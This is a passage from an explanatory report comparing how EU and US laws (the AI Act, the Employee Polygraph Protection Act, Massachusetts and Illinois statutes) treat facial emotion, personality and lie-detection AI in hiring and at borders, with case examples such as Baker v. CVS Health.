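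Vendors can easily exploit the distinction between emotion and personality. Hickman and colleagues' models gave higher extraversion scores to people whose smiles varied more in strength. A vendor that once reported "enthusiasm" from such smiles could report "extraversion" instead and argue that the ban no longer applied. The product's legality would then depend on which label the vendor chose, and the Act does not clearly require the vendor to prove that the label is right.

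### A lie detector at a border

Under the draft guidelines, border lie detectors are high-risk but not banned in themselves. The tools listed include those that analyse microexpressions, gaze and posture. One example is a system that analyses a traveller's responses during an interview and gives the officer a "supplementary credibility indicator". iBorderCtrl's lie detector would fit this category.

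The iBorderCtrl developers defended their system by saying that a human makes the final decision. Under the draft, such a system would still be high-risk, because officers may rely too heavily on the software. A general trustworthiness score built up over time might count as illegal social scoring, and a tool that predicted future crimes from a traveller's gaze might break the ban on predicting crime solely from profiling or personality. A tool classified as high-risk must still comply with border, asylum and data-protection law.

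A border lie detector that infers fear would also count as emotion recognition. Under the draft, an outside body would therefore have to assess it. If the detector did not infer emotion, its provider would normally carry out the assessment. As in hiring, the stricter rule applies to developers who say their system works by inferring emotion.

The doubts in Recital 44 seem to support a ban at borders as much as in offices. The draft repeats those doubts almost word for word, and an asylum seeker has even less freedom to walk away than a job applicant. A government could argue that it has a stronger interest in finding smugglers than an employer has in finding cheerful staff, and that officers can check a suspicion by other means. But that interest justifies the tool only if the tool helps officers decide whom to check, and the published tests of iBorderCtrl do not show that it would.

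### When the EU rules apply

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Companies that break them face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, notes that they rolled back nothing already in force. The emotion ban therefore still applies, but the high-risk duties for personality scores and border lie detectors will start 16 months later than planned.

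No authority is known to have fined anyone under the emotion ban. The Dutch data-protection authority asked the public for comments on the ban in October 2024, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. Europe's best-known fine for emotion analysis came under data-protection law in 2022, when Hungary's regulator fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints for using software that estimated callers' emotions from their voices.

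### The US ban on lie detectors at work

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers in the United States from asking applicants or staff to take a lie detector test. It covers polygraphs, voice stress analysers and any similar mechanical or electrical device used to give "a diagnostic opinion regarding the honesty or dishonesty of an individual". A camera system sold as a lie detector seems to fit this definition, although no court is known to have applied the Act to one.

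The Act does not apply to government employers. It lets private employers use lie detectors in a few situations, such as a theft investigation, but the device must generally be a polygraph. Facial analysis could therefore be illegal even where a polygraph is allowed. The Labor Department's rules do not count written honesty tests as lie detectors, so an employer may give applicants an Honesty-Humility questionnaire but might break the law by using a camera to score the same trait.

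Massachusetts has a broader law. It covers any "device, mechanism, instrument or written examination" used for "purporting" to help detect deception, verify truthfulness or give a diagnostic opinion about honesty. Because of the word "purporting", a test can be illegal whether or not it works. Job applications must also carry a notice that lie detector tests are unlawful.

### Baker v. CVS Health and later cases

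Brendan Baker applied for a supply-chain job with the pharmacy chain CVS around January 2021. CVS had him record a HireVue interview and did not hire him. He sued, claiming that the interview was an illegal lie detector test and that the application lacked the required notice.

According to the complaint, the questions in such interviews included "What does integrity mean to you?", and software from the company Affectiva analysed applicants' facial expressions, eye contact and voices. HireVue had allegedly advertised that it could help with "lie detection" and screening out "embellishers". HireVue says it stopped using facial analysis in new assessments in March 2020, so it is uncertain whether software analysed Baker's face. At this stage of the case, the court had to assume the allegations were true.

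CVS asked the court to dismiss only the claim about the missing notice. Judge Patti Saris refused in February 2024, holding in *Baker v. CVS Health Corporation* that the statute allows applicants to sue over the notice and that Baker had described a real injury. The notice would have "primed him to view the interview more critically", even though it would not have told him that a HireVue interview was a lie detector test. Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024) reports that CVS settled in July 2024. The court never decided whether the interview was a lie detector test or whether it could detect lies.

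Applicants' lawyers have brought dozens of class actions in Massachusetts arguing that AI interview tools are lie detectors, according to Fisher Phillips' *When Is AI Use in Massachusetts Illegal*. In October 2025, a federal judge dismissed a claim by Mozart Saint Cyr, who had taken a HireVue interview for JPMorgan. The judge held that an employer breaks the law only if it uses a test to judge truthfulness, and that Saint Cyr had not shown that JPMorgan did so. The test's accuracy matters little under this reading. In an example from the opinion, quoted in Mass. Lawyers Weekly's *Employment* (2025), an employer who gave an IQ test in the belief that people with certain scores are deceitful would probably break the law, even if the belief were baseless. At a hearing in July 2026, appeal judges also seemed doubtful that JPMorgan had broken the law, according to Cullen (2026), in *1st Circ.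 Skeptical That JPMorgan AI Tool Broke Mass. Law*, but no decision is known.

Judges have ruled both ways in other cases. *AT&T Wins Toss Of Job-Seeker's 'Lie Detector' Claims* (Manganis, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a judge dismissed a claim that AT&T had used a lie detector by telling applicants to answer a job assessment honestly. Two weeks later, another judge allowed a claim about Amazon's work-style assessment to proceed. The complaint quoted Amazon as saying it used the tool to spot "suspicious behavior" such as fabrications, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Unable to Slip Job-Seeker's Lie Detector AI Claims* (2026).

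Laws that focus on a system's purpose give vendors a reason to change their advertising rather than their software, so a system could produce the same scores under a less risky name. Fisher Phillips advises employers to avoid vendors that promise "honesty scoring" or "deception detection", and to ask existing vendors to update such language.

### Notice and consent in Illinois

Since 2020, the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act has regulated employers' use of AI to analyse applicants' recorded interviews. Before the interview, employers must tell applicants that AI may be used, explain how it works and what general characteristics it evaluates, and get their consent. Applicants can ask the employer to delete the video. An employer that relies solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person must also report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. The Act does not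 require evidence that the analysis works, and it specifies no penalty for violations.

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 has more force. A company must give written notice and obtain a written release before it scans someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, so a company that negligently scanned 5,000 applicants without permission could owe $5 million. In 2024, a federal judge in *Deyerler v. HireVue* let a group of applicants proceed with their main claims under this law. But a company that meets the notice and release requirements can scan faces even if the score it produces is meaningless.

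Nutter's *The Latest in Labor, Employment + Benefits* (2026) lists Connecticut as the latest US state to require employers to disclose their use of AI, after California, Colorado and others.

### Bans, proof and consent compared

Notice is easy to give, leaves the choice to the applicant, and can expose doubtful products to outside criticism. But someone who needs a job can't easily refuse, and knowing that software will analyse their face doesn't help them judge whether the result will mean anything. Consent is even less useful at a border, where a traveller who refuses might be turned away.

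A rule requiring proof of accuracy is the most attractive approach in principle, because it would allow accurate products and stop inaccurate ones. But the developer often chooses the test, and a lie detector can do well in a role-play and still be wrong about nearly every traveller it flags. A useful rule would have to specify the kind of people tested, the source of the labels and the base rate.

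One argument against a ban is that it could stay in force after the evidence behind it has changed. If a company later showed that it could measure emotions reliably, an EU employer still could not use the product to choose staff. A ban may also discourage investment in research, because companies have less reason to study something they can't sell. And it leaves human interviewers free to judge applicants by their faces.

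In October 2022, the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warned organisations against relying on emotion analysis. Its deputy commissioner, Stephen Bonner, said that such technologies "may not work yet, or indeed ever". The ICO said it had not yet seen one that met data-protection requirements. A warning is easier to revise than a statute, but companies are also freer to ignore it.

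The AI Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, which weakens the objection about research. Lawmakers can also revisit the ban, as they did in 2026 when they added two new prohibitions to the same article. Part of the case for the ban would remain even if better evidence showed that these systems work, because a system that could accurately read employees' feelings would be more intrusive than one that could not.

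A ban also protects people from mistakes that nobody would otherwise discover. Employers never see how rejected applicants would have performed, so they can use a bad facial score for years without any obvious sign of failure. For emotion and deception scores in hiring, the case for a ban seems stronger, because the evidence is weak, applicants have little power to refuse, and structured interviews are a better alternative. Personality scores have similar problems in hiring, and the difference in their legal treatment has little basis in the evidence.

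### Whether the law requires construct validity

None of these laws has a general requirement that companies show that a facial score measures the trait or state it is named after. The bans apply whether or not the score is valid, and the notice laws allow an invalid score if the applicant agrees to it.

The EU's duties for high-risk systems come closer to requiring evidence that a score measures personality. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", but does not specify what a personality score has to match. A vendor could train a model on the ChaLearn clips and truthfully declare an accuracy of 0.91, although always guessing the average score does nearly as well. Article 10 requires providers to set out their assumptions about what their data are "supposed to measure and represent". The vendor would have to state that it treats strangers' impressions as measures of personality,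 but it is not clear that it would have to test that assumption. Regulators could still decide that accuracy is "appropriate" only if independent measures of the trait support the score.

In the United States, discrimination law can require evidence of validity, but usually only after a test has produced unequal results. If a facial score fails the four-fifths rule for Black applicants, for example, the employer may have to show that the test is related to the job. The federal Uniform Guidelines of 1978 describe three kinds of evidence for this: that the test predicts performance, that it samples the work itself, or that it has construct validity. They rule out the second kind for tests of traits such as personality.

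An employer could therefore show that the score predicts job performance without showing that it measures personality. Even that would be difficult, because few employers have enough performance records to detect a correlation as weak as the one estimated earlier for a facial conscientiousness score. But a meaningless score could well pass the four-fifths rule, and the employer might then never have to justify it. In 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, though applicants can still sue.

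The Americans with Disabilities Act has a stricter rule for applicants whose disability impairs their senses, speech or use of their hands. The employer must choose and give each test so that the results reflect what it "purports to measure" rather than the impairment. This comes close to requiring construct validity. It could protect an applicant whose speech was affected by a stroke, but perhaps not one whose only symptom is reduced facial movement.
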